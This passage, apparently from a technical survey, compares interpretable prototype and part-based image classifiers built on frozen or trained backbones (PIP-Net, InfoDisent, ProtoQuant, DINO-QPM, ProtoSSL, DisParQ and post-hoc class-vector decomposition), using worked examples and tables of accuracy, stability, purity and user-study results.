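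Schaffer and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why accuracy doesn't guarantee readability. They constructed a simple classification task and a one-layer transformer that can solve it perfectly with many sets of weights. Some sets give aligned maps, some give inverted maps, and others give maps with almost no contrast. All of these sets produce the same predictions, so a training loss based on predictions can't favour weights that give readable maps. In experiments with small transformers, changing only the random seed sometimes changed the type of map.

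The toy model doesn't explain why DINOv2-Large in particular is hard to read. The test is also narrow, because it covers only whole objects and uses only the classification head. DINOv2-Large had the highest accuracy of any network in Li and colleagues' binding experiments, so its patch tokens clearly contain information about objects. Reading that information took a probe trained on thousands of labelled outlines, whereas patch decoding uses only the network's existing head.

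## Prototype classifiers on frozen pretrained backbones

Pretrained vision transformers contain a lot of information about parts, so a prototype classifier may not need to train its own feature extractor. ProtoPNet and most of its descendants fine-tune the whole backbone to suit their prototypes, but several newer classifiers freeze a pretrained backbone and train only an interpretable head. On ImageNet, the best of these heads are 0.5 to 3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary head on the same backbone. However, they need many prototypes per class to get that close, and people still can't interpret the features that the prototypes match.

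### From PIP-Net to InfoDisent

Most of these heads are based partly on PIP-Net, a 2023 descendant of ProtoPNet. Its backbone turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and each channel (one position in the vectors) acts as a prototype. Schlinge and colleagues call such prototypes indirect, because the model doesn't compare the features with a stored example. At every location, a softmax turns the channels into shares that sum to 1, which pushes each region of the image towards a single prototype. PIP-Net then takes each prototype's highest share in the image and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these shares. The weights can't be negative, so a prototype can add to a class's score but never subtract from it. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares the model to a scoring sheet for this reason.

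PIP-Net trains its backbone and head together, as *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) also uses channels as prototypes but freezes the backbone. A channel in a frozen backbone may respond to several unrelated things, so InfoDisent first multiplies every feature vector by a learned orthogonal matrix. This rotation preserves distances and angles, so it loses no information, and it can align a channel with a single visual concept.

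For each rotated channel, InfoDisent uses only the two most extreme values in the image:

pooled value = max(0, largest value) − max(0, −smallest value)

Suppose a channel has the values 3.0, 0.2, 0 and −1.2 at four locations. The pooled value is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8, whereas an ordinary head would average all four values and get 0.5. Only two locations contribute to the 1.8, so an explanation can be limited to those two. The last layer again has non-negative weights, which Struski and colleagues describe as allowing only positive reasoning. But a pooled value can be negative, so a channel can still lower a class's score.

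People interpret a channel by looking at the five training images that activate it most. For a photograph of an agaric mushroom, Struski and colleagues read the five main channels as a cap, a white stem, a reddish shine, a strawberry-like texture and mossy ground. The last of these is background, which the explanation makes visible.

### How ProtoQuant classifies an image

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) replaces the channels with a codebook, a list of learned vectors each representing a kind of image region. It learns the codebook first, without labels. Training assigns each feature vector **z** from the frozen backbone to the code **c** with the highest cosine similarity, then moves that code to reduce the squared distance ‖**z** − **c**‖². This is a form of clustering, so each code ends up near the middle of a group of similar regions. As a rule of thumb, the paper uses ten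 codes per class.

A second stage trains the head with labels while the codes stay fixed. At each location, the share of code *m* is

*p*ₘ = exp(cos(**z**, **c**ₘ)/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(cos(**z**, **c**ₖ)/*τ*)

where the temperature *τ* is 0.1. (The formula in the paper multiplies by the temperature, but the paper also explains that lower values sharpen the competition, which fits division.) ProtoQuant then keeps each code's highest share in the image and computes class scores with non-negative weights, as PIP-Net does.

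Suppose a codebook has three codes and a photograph has two regions. The table gives hypothetical cosine similarities and the resulting shares.

| Region | Streaked-head code | Barred-wing code | Leaf code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.6 → 0.05 | 0.3 → 0.00 |
| Wing | 0.5 → 0.05 | 0.8 → 0.94 | 0.4 → 0.02 |
| Highest share | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

If the weights for "sparrow" are 2, 1 and 0, its score is about 2.8. If the weights for "wren" are 0, 2 and 1, its score is about 1.9, so the model outputs "sparrow".

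In Janusz and colleagues' model, each prototype is a code that resembles an average of many regions, and people interpret it by looking at the training patches closest to it. They describe these prototypes as grounded in the training data, but the link is looser than in ProtoPNet, whose projection step makes every prototype identical to a feature vector from one real photograph.

Classes also share codes, so the patches shown for one code can come from several classes, which may make the codes harder to interpret. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, people found ProtoPool, which shares prototypes across classes, significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet.

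### Accuracy on ImageNet

Janusz and colleagues compared ProtoQuant with InfoDisent and with an ordinary head on three backbones pretrained on ImageNet.

| Backbone | Ordinary head | ProtoQuant | Gap (points) | InfoDisent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 3.0 | 67.80% | 13.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 1.3 | 82.80% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | 0.6 | 79.20% | 1.5 |

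The baseline for ViT-B/16 averages the patch tokens because ProtoQuant discards the class token so that every match has a location. With the class token, the ordinary network scores 81.07%, 0.9 points more than ProtoQuant. All three gaps are still much smaller than the 9.6 points that ProtoPNet lost on ImageNet with a ResNet-34.

ProtoQuant's lead over InfoDisent depends heavily on the backbone. On ConvNeXt-Large, a modern convolutional network, the two differ by less than the variation between ProtoQuant's own runs. Struski and colleagues write that InfoDisent matches ordinary networks on ImageNet. This is roughly true for the two newer backbones, but on ResNet-50 InfoDisent trails the ordinary network by 13 points. Part of that gap may come from the choice of baseline weights. The older ResNet-50 weights score only 76.13%, so if InfoDisent's result used them, the gap would be 8.3 points.

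All three backbones had already learned from ImageNet before the prototypes were added. The comparison therefore measures how much of their existing ability they keep with a prototype layer, which is an easier test than learning the classes through prototypes. The backbone also limits the accuracy a prototype classifier can reach. ProtoQuant's best result is 5.5 points below DINOv3's linear probe, but ConvNeXt-Large with its ordinary head already trails DINOv3 by most of that difference.

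Freezing the backbone saves computation, cutting the time for one round of training on bird images from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds. But Janusz and colleagues used four GPUs with 96 GB of memory each for ImageNet, so their success doesn't show that the method would fit on the 24 GB GPU where TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory.

On CUB-200-2011, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, compared with 88.4% for an ordinary head and 84.3% for PIP-Net. With ResNet-50, it reached 82.5%, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary head and 85.5% for ProtoPool, which trains its backbone. Training the backbone may therefore be worthwhile when it is old or poorly suited to the task.

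### The cost of using fewer prototypes

The ImageNet comparison doesn't limit how many prototypes a class can use. Ten per class would give 10,000 across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and any of them can contribute to any class. A single prediction could therefore depend on thousands of contributions, which is more than a person can inspect.

Janusz and colleagues measured how shorter explanations affect performance on CUB-200-2011. For each species, they kept only the codes with the largest weights and set the other weights to zero. They also tested fine-tuning the codes after this pruning.

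| Prototypes allowed per species | Accuracy, original codes | Accuracy, fine-tuned codes |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 87.76% | – |
| 50 | 85.12% | – |
| 20 | 77.48% | – |
| 10 | 67.21% | 86.07% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 78.24% |
| 1 | 31.26% | 42.03% |

With the original codes, limiting each species to 50 prototypes lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and a limit of ten lowered it by 20.6. Total codebook size mattered far less. Accuracy was 86.04% with 500 codes, 87.67% with 4,000 and 87.44% with 128,000. Janusz and colleagues conclude that a frozen backbone spreads the information that distinguishes species across many prototypes.

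Fine-tuning recovers most of the accuracy lost at ten prototypes, which is about as many as ProtoPNet uses per species. But it also uses labels to shift the codes, which originally summarised features that the backbone produces for real images, towards whatever separates the species. The ten-prototype version may therefore be less well grounded than the full one. The tests of ProtoQuant's stability don't cover the ten-prototype version, because they used a model with 87.92% accuracy, which is higher than that version reached.

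### Five features per class

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) reached high accuracy with only five features per class. It avoids prototypes because a network's similarity scores need not match human judgments of similarity, a problem Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated with ProtoPNet.

DINO-QPM starts with patch tokens from a frozen DINOv2 backbone. A small trained adapter network converts each token into a new set of features, and the model averages each feature over the image. An optimisation procedure then selects 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class. It favours features that correlate with their class, differ from one another and highlight small regions. After a final round of training, a class's score is the unweighted sum of its five features. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50, so 200 species can easily have different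 sets.

Similar species can share most of their features. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five, so only the fifth distinguishes them. For Brewer's blackbird, the fifth highlights the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart.

DINO-QPM scored 88.3% on CUB-200-2011 (birds) and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for Zimmermann and colleagues' linear probe on the class token. Changing the number of features altered accuracy by less than one point. The lead on birds depends on a weak baseline. Pardyl and colleagues' linear probe on a frozen DINOv2 backbone reached 90.4%, which would put DINO-QPM 2.1 points behind. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their probe scores lower than the one in the original DINOv2 work, which combined features from several layers.

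DINO-QPM's adapter is the reason it stays accurate with so few features when ProtoQuant's original codes do not. Adding layers to the adapter made no measurable difference when the number of features was unlimited, but it greatly improved the sparse version. The explanation is short because the adapter, another opaque network, has already reorganised the information. People can check which five features produced a score, but not how the adapter computed those features.

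Accuracy also depends on the backbone. DINO-QPM scored 83.4% with the small DINOv2 model, 88.3% with the base model and 86.5% with the large one, but only 37.1% with the original DINO. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test DINO-QPM on ImageNet, where 50 features would have to distinguish 1,000 much more varied classes.

### Learning prototypes before the labels

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback outside vision, working mainly with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their model first learns 1,000 prototypes and an encoder without labels by making recordings from the same patient activate similar prototypes. For a new task, a matching algorithm assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis, choosing those that respond more strongly when the diagnosis is present. The method then replaces each prototype with the closest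 matching segment from a real recording, as ProtoPNet does with photographs.

Song and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. With the encoder and prototypes frozen, ProtoSSL beat a prototype model trained from scratch on two of six datasets and trailed it by up to 0.019 on the other four. After fine-tuning, ProtoSSL was the best prototype model on all six.

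The most relevant baseline uses the same kind of encoder and pretraining but has no prototype layer. It outperformed the prototype model on four of the six datasets. On one dataset, raising the number of prototypes from 14 to 83 per diagnosis closed the gap when at least 8,000 labelled recordings were available. As with ProtoQuant, matching the baseline required more prototypes than most people would want to read.

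Freezing may still produce better prototypes. Seven final-year medical students judged 91.4% of ProtoSSL's frozen prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the model trained from scratch, although that model was more accurate on the dataset. The students saw only cases that both models had classified correctly, so the study doesn't show whether better prototypes help people catch a model's mistakes.

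### Stability and part purity

Janusz and colleagues also ran the stability test from Sacha and colleagues, which changes pixels outside the region an explanation highlights. The table includes ProtoViT, a prototype model that trains a vision transformer. "Overtaken by" is the average number of prototypes from other classes that became stronger than the originally strongest one.

| Model | Similarity lost | Overtaken by | Accuracy |
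|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.80% | 0.34 | 87.92% → 86.19% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.21% → 84.86% |
| ProtoViT | 2.92% | 1.28 | 85.40% → 82.80% |
| InfoDisent, vision transformer | 0.11% | 13.66 | 83.66% → 67.21% |

InfoDisent's accuracy fell by 16.5 points, twice as much as ProtoPNet's. Its strongest prototype hardly changed, but other prototypes became stronger and altered the prediction. A stable explanation for one prototype is therefore weak evidence that the decision is stable.

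InfoDisent's backbone is also frozen, so freezing can't explain ProtoQuant's better result. The softmax may help because it limits every score to between 0 and 1. It could also make the model look more robust than it is. When the softmax output is very uneven, it changes little in response to small input changes, so the gradients can be too small to guide a gradient-based search.

The highlighted regions were less stable than the scores. With DeiT-Small, ProtoQuant scored 20.3 on the test's measure of how far the highlighted box moves, which is not much better than ProtoPNet's 24.0, while InfoDisent scored 0.37. Janusz and colleagues attribute the instability to inaccurate methods of displaying prototypes, but the box would still mislead a person who relies on it.

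Purity measures how consistently a prototype matches one part. It is the share of the prototype's ten closest image patches that show the same labelled part. If six patches show a beak, three an eye and one a wing, the purity is 0.6.

| Model | Backbone training | Purity on CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, original | Whole backbone | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet | Whole backbone | 0.46 |
| ProtoPool | Whole backbone | 0.36 |
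| ProtoQuant | None | 0.47 |
| PIP-Net, modified | Final stage only | 0.34 |

The original PIP-Net uses an unusually fine 28-by-28 grid of features, while the modified version uses the standard 7-by-7 grid and trains only the last stage of the backbone. Because the grid and the training changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop from 0.93 to 0.34. Each cell of the coarser grid covers sixteen times the area and often contains several parts, so the grid alone could account for much of the drop. ProtoQuant does better than the modified PIP-Net, but fewer than half of a typical prototype's ten closest patches show the same part.

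Even the original PIP-Net may be less consistent than its score of 0.93 indicates, because the measure covers only the ten closest patches. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of a PIP-Net prototype that combines throats and heads of different colours.

Training the backbone also lets researchers spread prototypes over more of the object. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) reports that six of ten ProtoPNet prototypes for one class matched nearly identical wing patterns. Lin and Wright gave each of a class's ten prototypes its own attention head, added a loss that keeps the prototypes distinct, and penalised matches on the background. With a DenseNet-161 backbone, accuracy on CUB-200-2011 rose from 76.13% for ProtoPNet to 81.69%. Their diversity score, which is higher when prototypes overlap less and cover the parts more evenly, rose from 0.152 to 0.427. They did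 not compare the model with an unconstrained network, but Tan and colleagues' DenseNet-161 scored 85.9%, so the accuracy gap is probably still several points.

### What the backbone leaves unexplained

A readable classification head shows how matches become a class score, but not why the backbone placed two image regions close together. ProtoQuant might match a bird's head to a code whose nearest training patches are also heads, but the feature vectors could be similar because of the plumage, the lighting or the image's compression. Hoffmann and colleagues' ProtoPNets learned to rely on compression artefacts. A backbone that had learned this shortcut before being frozen would pass it on to any classification head.

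The location of a match is also less certain than it looks, because attention lets a token at the beak contain information about the wings or the background. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that DINO-QPM does worse with the large DINOv2 model because that model's patch tokens contain too little information about the whole image. If they are right, the accuracy of a head that highlights individual patches depends partly on information from elsewhere in the image.

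Song and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting each ECG into one-second windows and encoding each one separately, so only the highlighted second could have produced the match. Doing the same with photographs would mean running the backbone on many small crops, and the patch tokens would lose the context that makes them so useful.

Defenders of these models can reply that people can check and correct a classifier without understanding every feature. Janusz and colleagues argue that stable, grounded prototypes let people audit a model and remove unwanted concepts without retraining it. In the sparrow example, setting the barred-wing code's weights to zero would lower the sparrow's score by 0.94 and the wren's by 1.87. The effect of deleting a feature inside the backbone would be harder to predict.

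Some evidence suggests that such editing works. *PIPNet3D* (2024) describes a version of PIP-Net that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with at most 11 prototypes. Suppressing prototypes without a coherent pattern did not significantly change classification performance. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a system that adjusts PIP-Net's prototypes interactively to suit each user.

Editing is most convincing when a fault appears as a separate, recognisable prototype, such as the mossy ground behind a mushroom. It is harder when a class depends on dozens of codes, as in the full version of ProtoQuant, because removing one code may leave the same clue in several others. Editing also can't fix a shortcut that nobody notices, such as a compression artefact encoded in a prototype that looks like an ordinary wing. ProtoQuant's pruning tests removed codes because their weights were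 low, so they don't show whether a person could find and remove a misleading one.

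## DisParQ: describing an image with sixteen discrete parts

DisParQ limits each image to 16 part concepts and their appearance codes, whereas a prediction from the full version of ProtoQuant can depend on thousands of codes. DisParQ is still almost as accurate as its frozen backbone, but Pardyl and colleagues show in their 2026 preprint that much of this accuracy depends on the appearance codes, which are harder to interpret than the parts.

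### How DisParQ builds a description

DisParQ learns its concepts from frozen DINOv2 features, without class labels:

1. A small module blends the patch tokens from the backbone's last four layers. A pretrained network then enlarges the 16-by-16 grid of tokens to 32 by 32.
2. DisParQ compares the feature vector **z** at each location with 1,024 learned prototypes **w**ₙ, one for each concept. The share of concept *n* is exp(−‖**z** − **w**ₙ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖**z** − **w**ₖ‖²).
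3. It averages each concept's shares over the image and keeps the 16 highest-scoring concepts, after a correction that stops a few common ones from dominating.
4. Each location goes to whichever of the 16 concepts fits it best, so the regions never overlap.
5. For each concept, DisParQ takes a weighted average of the features, in which better-matching locations count for more. It scales this average and the prototype to length 1 and subtracts one from the other. The difference, called the residual, records how this beak differs from a typical beak.
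6. Product quantization turns the residual into a code. After a learned projection, it splits the numbers into 16 groups and replaces each group with the nearest of 64 stored vectors.
7. A three-layer transformer, the decoder, receives the concept, appearance code and position for each location. From these it predicts the backbone's class token.

Suppose the squared distances from one location to the "beak", "wing" and "sky" prototypes are 1, 3 and 4. If these are the only concepts, their shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, and the location is assigned to "beak". Suppose also that the projected residual for the beak is (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.3), and quantization uses two groups with two stored vectors each. The stored vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the first group and (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second. The nearest are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the code is "first, second" and the decoder receives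 (1, 0, −0.5, 0.5).

The real model uses 10 bits to specify one of the 1,024 concepts and 96 bits to specify its appearance. A whole image takes 5,792 bits: 160 for the concepts, 1,536 for their appearance and 4,096 for the map of regions.

One loss trains the decoder to produce a vector with a high cosine similarity to DINOv2's class token. Other losses favour smooth regions, distinct concepts, and concepts that move with the object when the image rotates or shifts. The first stage of training uses the residuals as continuous vectors, and the second freezes the concepts and learns the codes.

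### Accuracy compared with the backbone

The table compares linear probes on DINOv2's class token and on the vector that DisParQ rebuilds.

| Dataset | Classes | DINOv2 | DisParQ | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 83.4% | 83.2% | 0.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 55.4% | 55.3% | 0.1 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.1 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 90.4% | 89.4% | 1.0 |
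| Stanford Cars | 196 | 93.2% | 91.0% | 2.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 0.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.0 |

DisParQ's ImageNet gap is smaller than any of ProtoQuant's, but its baseline is not the strongest available for this backbone. Schaffer and colleagues report 84.4% for the same model with its usual head, which would make the gap 1.2 points, although some of that may come from differences in how the two teams trained their heads.

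The loss is largest on cars, where DisParQ also trails DINO-QPM by 3.0 points. DINO-QPM had the advantage of using class labels to train its features.

Pardyl and colleagues trained a separate DisParQ for each dataset, so the bird and car results come from different sets of 1,024 concepts. The ImageNet result is better evidence that one set can cover many kinds of object.

The accuracy loss also depends on the backbone. On PartImageNet, DisParQ lost 0.1 points with DINOv2, 1.9 with DINOv3, and 3.5 with CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP with cleaner patch features. All three backbones are base-size, so it is unknown whether the loss would grow with larger ones.

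### How much of the accuracy comes from parts

Removing the appearance codes from a trained DisParQ lowered its accuracy on PartImageNet by 12.2 points, from 89.0% to 76.7%. When Pardyl and colleagues trained the model without these codes from the start, so that the concepts could adapt, the loss was 9.0 points. The parts and their positions are therefore enough to classify most of these images, but not to match the backbone. The loss could be larger for bird species, which nearly all have the same parts.

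Shorter codes can make DisParQ more readable with a modest further loss of accuracy. When each concept was limited to 64 possible appearances, which takes 6 bits instead of 96, accuracy fell by 1.7 points. A person could look through 64 kinds of beak, but not the 64¹⁶ combinations that the default code allows.

The codes seem to record what kind of object a part belongs to. Within one concept for the heads of four-legged animals, the codes for tigers, leopards and cougars formed separate groups. Within a concept for car grilles, the codes nearest to a Mercedes-Benz C-Class grille came from the same model of car. These parts look different, but patch tokens also carry context, so the code for a leopard's head might also depend partly on its body or surroundings.

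An experiment on naming the concepts gives similar evidence. Pardyl and colleagues used a model that connects images with text to choose names from a list of about 102,000. In a DisParQ trained on PartImageNet, adding the appearance codes to the concepts raised the share of names that fitted the object in PASCAL VOC photographs from 41.3% to 61.5%, but slightly lowered the share that fitted the labelled part in PartImageNet, from 23.2% to 21.7%. DisParQ accounts for only some of the low accuracy on parts, because names chosen directly from the image-text model's features fitted just 26.0% of them.

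Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the regions are sensible parts. With four concepts per image instead of 16, accuracy was 0.5 points higher, but the average overlap between the regions and the labelled parts fell from 35.9% to 20.6%. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the loss that smooths the regions, which replaces the total variation penalty from *PDiscoFormer*, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, but a measure of how consistently concepts match the same part halved.

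Both tests used continuous appearance vectors of 768 numbers each, the same size as the class token the decoder has to predict. Even a few badly chosen regions could therefore carry enough information for accurate classification.

The decoder has 23.4 million weights, about a quarter as many as the backbone, and its attention layers can combine parts in ways that people can't follow. However, replacing those layers with a plain average over all locations lowered accuracy on PartImageNet by only 1.3 points. That version adds up the parts' contributions before a final rescaling and linear layer, so it is closer to ProtoPNet's readable sum. This test also used continuous appearance vectors, so the loss in accuracy could differ with discrete codes.

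### Comparison with other ways of finding parts

Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ's regions with the part outlines in PartImageNet, using several measures:

- Purity is the share of the object's area where the labelled part is the one that the local concept most often marks.
- Overlap pairs regions with labelled parts in each image and averages how well they coincide.
- Consistency finds the best concept for each part and measures their overlap across all images that contain either one.
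- Retrieval starts with a labelled part, such as a wing, and searches other images for the region with the most similar mix of concepts. The score is the share of top results that show the same part.

The comparison includes four sparse autoencoders, which describe each patch with a few features from a large dictionary. CFM is the only one built on a text-aligned backbone, CLIP-DINOiser. The PIP-Net and ProtoQuant rows show results from the first training stage, before either model uses class labels.

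| Method | Purity | Overlap | Consistency | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 81.5% | 35.9% | 16.3% | 79.7% |
| ProtoQuant | 82.1% | 33.7% | 7.3% | 79.2% |
| PIP-Net | 68.5% | 29.0% | 10.2% | 66.6% |
| TopK SAE | 68.8% | 24.8% | 9.8% | 58.3% |
| PatchSAE | 76.2% | 25.0% | 4.4% | 48.6% |
| MSAE | 59.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% | 41.2% |
| CFM | 54.7% | 22.7% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| PDiscoFormer (50 parts, uses class labels) | 54.9% | 29.1% | 2.0% | 71.8% |

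DisParQ does well on all four measures, but ProtoQuant is about equal on purity and retrieval. DisParQ's clearest advantage is in consistency, although its score of 16.3% is still low. The score is low partly because PartImageNet labels a whole head as one part, while DisParQ often divides it into a snout, eyes, ears and fur, only one of which can be paired with the label. The images on which DisParQ did worst relative to other methods were mostly close-ups of heads. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that DisParQ also makes real mistakes by grouping unrelated things.

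Bird parts were harder to retrieve. On CUB-200-2011, the top result showed the same part 36.8% of the time for DisParQ, 30.9% for ProtoQuant and 45.8% for a PDiscoFormer with 16 parts. Chance was 7.1%. PDiscoFormer's maps also located the labelled points on birds more accurately, with an average error of 2.9% of the image size, compared with 9.4% for DisParQ. PDiscoFormer used class labels and larger images, and either could explain the difference.

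DisParQ's lead over sparse autoencoders in classification comes mostly from the features it rebuilds and has little to do with parts. On PartImageNet, DisParQ scored 89.2%, and MSAE, the best of the autoencoders, scored 85.6%. DisParQ rebuilds the class token, on which a linear probe scores 89.3%. MSAE rebuilds patch tokens, and a probe on their average scores only 85.7%. Each method therefore scores 0.1 points below a probe on the features it rebuilds. MSAE had an easier task in this test because it was not limited to 16 features per image.

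The team that developed DisParQ also ran most of these comparisons. Some of its choices favoured the competing methods, such as picking the best settings for each sparse autoencoder using scores on the evaluation images. But DisParQ's default settings had the highest consistency of the 20 combinations the team tried on PartImageNet, so its own score may be slightly too high.

The team also changed ProtoQuant for the main comparison by skipping a step in its published recipe, which fine-tunes the backbone on the target dataset's class labels before freezing it. Restoring the fine-tuning raised the linear-probe accuracy of ProtoQuant's first stage on cars from 87.0% to 93.8%, above DisParQ's 91.0%. On PartImageNet, though, fine-tuning reduced ProtoQuant's part retrieval from 79.2% to 30.7%. These results are evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and part quality that DisParQ's small accuracy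 gaps don't reveal.

### What people understood

In a study with 120 participants, Pardyl and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a concept in a new image. Participants saw the image patches that best matched a concept, then a new image with four marked regions. Their task was to choose the region the model had assigned to that concept, or "none of the above". Random guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

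| Method | All datasets | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

DisParQ was significantly better than both alternatives overall, but not significantly better than PIP-Net on birds. Participants also rated how consistently each concept showed the same feature. DisParQ had the highest average, though all three methods received similarly low ratings on PartImageNet.

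These results show that people can usually predict where a DisParQ concept will appear, although they chose wrongly about three times in ten. The study did not test the appearance codes. It also did not ask participants to judge whether the model's prediction was correct, which participants in *HIVE* did poorly with other prototype models.

To explain a prediction, DisParQ removes one concept at a time. It reassigns the concept's region to the best-fitting remaining concept, runs the decoder again and records how much the predicted class's score falls. In 25 examples, the four concepts with the largest falls accounted for 56–100% of the sum of all falls. A short list of parts can therefore cover most of the evidence for a class, although this sum leaves out concepts whose removal raises the score. The decoder also lets concepts interact, so the individual falls do not add up to the class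 score.

A concept's information may also come from outside its highlighted region, because the weighted average used to produce each appearance code can include features from other locations. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that the map doesn't show which pixels caused a prediction. They did not report results on the stability test from Sacha and colleagues.

DisParQ's explanations also apply to its own predictions, not to those of DINOv2, the backbone it imitates. In one PartImageNet experiment, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.92 to DINOv2's originals. Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can still misclassify different images, so explaining a DINOv2 error requires analysing DINOv2 directly.

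## Recovering parts from a network after training

Post-hoc methods look for parts inside an existing network instead of training a new model to imitate it. The network's predictions don't change, so the main question is whether the network really uses the parts that the method finds, rather than how much accuracy is lost. A decomposition of the last layer can guarantee that the parts add up to the prediction, but not that each part represents what a person would infer from its pictures.

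### Splitting a class vector into parts

Tan and colleagues start with a trained network whose last layer multiplies the feature vector **x** at each location by a class vector **v** and averages the results. They split **v** into *k* part vectors, one class at a time:

1. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds the initial parts. It takes a matrix **F** of feature vectors from many images of the class and approximates it as **EP**. The rows of **P** are the *k* parts, and **E** records how much of each part is present at each location. Neither matrix can contain negative numbers, so parts can only add to one another. This tends to produce separate pieces, such as a head and a wing.
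2. A least-squares fit finds the coefficients *α*ᵢ that minimise ‖**v** − Σᵢ *α*ᵢ**p**ᵢ‖², where **p**ᵢ is the *i*th part.
3. The fit leaves a residual, **R** = **v** − Σᵢ *α*ᵢ**p**ᵢ. A numerical search divides **R** into shares **r**ᵢ and adds one to each part, which becomes *α*ᵢ**p**ᵢ + **r**ᵢ. The search favours shares whose heatmaps resemble those of the original parts.

The refined parts add up exactly to **v**, so their contributions add up to the class score. ProtoPNet's heatmaps don't have this property, because max pooling uses only the best-matching location in the highlighted area.

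Suppose each feature vector has three numbers and the class vector for a bird species is (3, 2, −1). NMF finds a head part, (1, 0, 0), and a wing part, (0, 1, 0). It leaves out the third number, which is usually small in this species. The best coefficients are 3 for the head and 2 for the wing, so the residual is (0, 0, −1). The table shows these vectors applied to a photograph with two locations.

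| Vector | At the head, (2, 0, 1) | At the wing, (0, 2, 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head part, scaled: (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wing part, scaled: (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Residual: (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Class vector: (3, 2, −1) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Suppose a similar species has the same wing but a head vector of (2, 0, 4). The scaled parts give both species a score of 5, so the difference between their full class vector scores, 4.5 for the correct species and 3 for the other, comes entirely from the residual.

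The search might split the residual into (1, −1, −0.5) for the head and (−1, 1, −0.5) for the wing. The refined head part is then (4, −1, −0.5) and contributes 2.75 to the score. The refined wing part is (−1, 3, −0.5) and contributes 1.75, for a total of 4.5.

### What the residual carries

Tan and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of three networks with and without the residual. One was CoC-Tiny, a small network that treats an image as a set of points.

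| Network | Three parts, unrefined | Ten parts, unrefined | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 16.4% | 28.4% | 75.1% |
| ViT-Base | 50.8% | 54.8% | 76.3% |
| CoC-Tiny | 45.1% | 54.3% | 71.9% |

The refined parts match the accuracy of the original ResNet-34, but this isn't evidence that they are meaningful, because any vectors that add up to **v**, even random ones, would give the same predictions. The unrefined results are more informative. Without the residual, the three-part version of ResNet-34 loses 58.7 points of accuracy.

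One reason for the loss is that NMF finds what the images of a class have in common, which may not be what separates them from other classes. A ResNet-34 class vector also has 512 numbers, and combinations of three vectors can't reproduce most vectors of that size. Because the coefficients come from a least-squares fit, the residual is at right angles to every initial part, so it affects the score of a feature vector only through whatever those parts can't reproduce in it.

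Most of ResNet-34's accuracy thus depends on information that the initial parts don't describe. After refinement, a heatmap may still highlight a bird's head, but the details that identify the species are in a share of the residual that nobody has interpreted. DisParQ's appearance codes have a similar role, although removing them reduced accuracy far less. The problem may be smaller than the 16.4% suggests, because the fit minimises the distance to each class vector rather than the number of mistakes.

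The residual can also be split in more than one way. In the bird example, shares of (1, 0, −0.5) and (−1, 0, −0.5) would leave each part's highest value in the right place and the total at 4.5, but the head would contribute 3.75 and the wing 0.75. The head's original contribution of 2.75 therefore depends partly on how the search divided the residual.

For vision transformers, the accuracy guarantee holds only if the network classifies from the average of its patch features, because the decomposition needs a score for each location. ViT-Base reaches 76.3% this way and 80.7% with the class token, so the version that Tan and colleagues explain is 4.4 points less accurate than the usual one. Its parts also overlap more in the image than those of the convolutional network.

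### Comparison with designed prototypes

Tan and colleagues also compared their parts with prototypes from interpretable-by-design models on CUB-200-2011, using the consistency and stability scores of Huang and colleagues. The table includes TesNet, one of the best of these models on both measures.

| Backbone | Consistency, post-hoc | Consistency, TesNet | Stability, post-hoc | Stability, TesNet |
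|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 62.3% | 53.3% | 79.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.0% | 48.6% | 76.0% | 60.0% |
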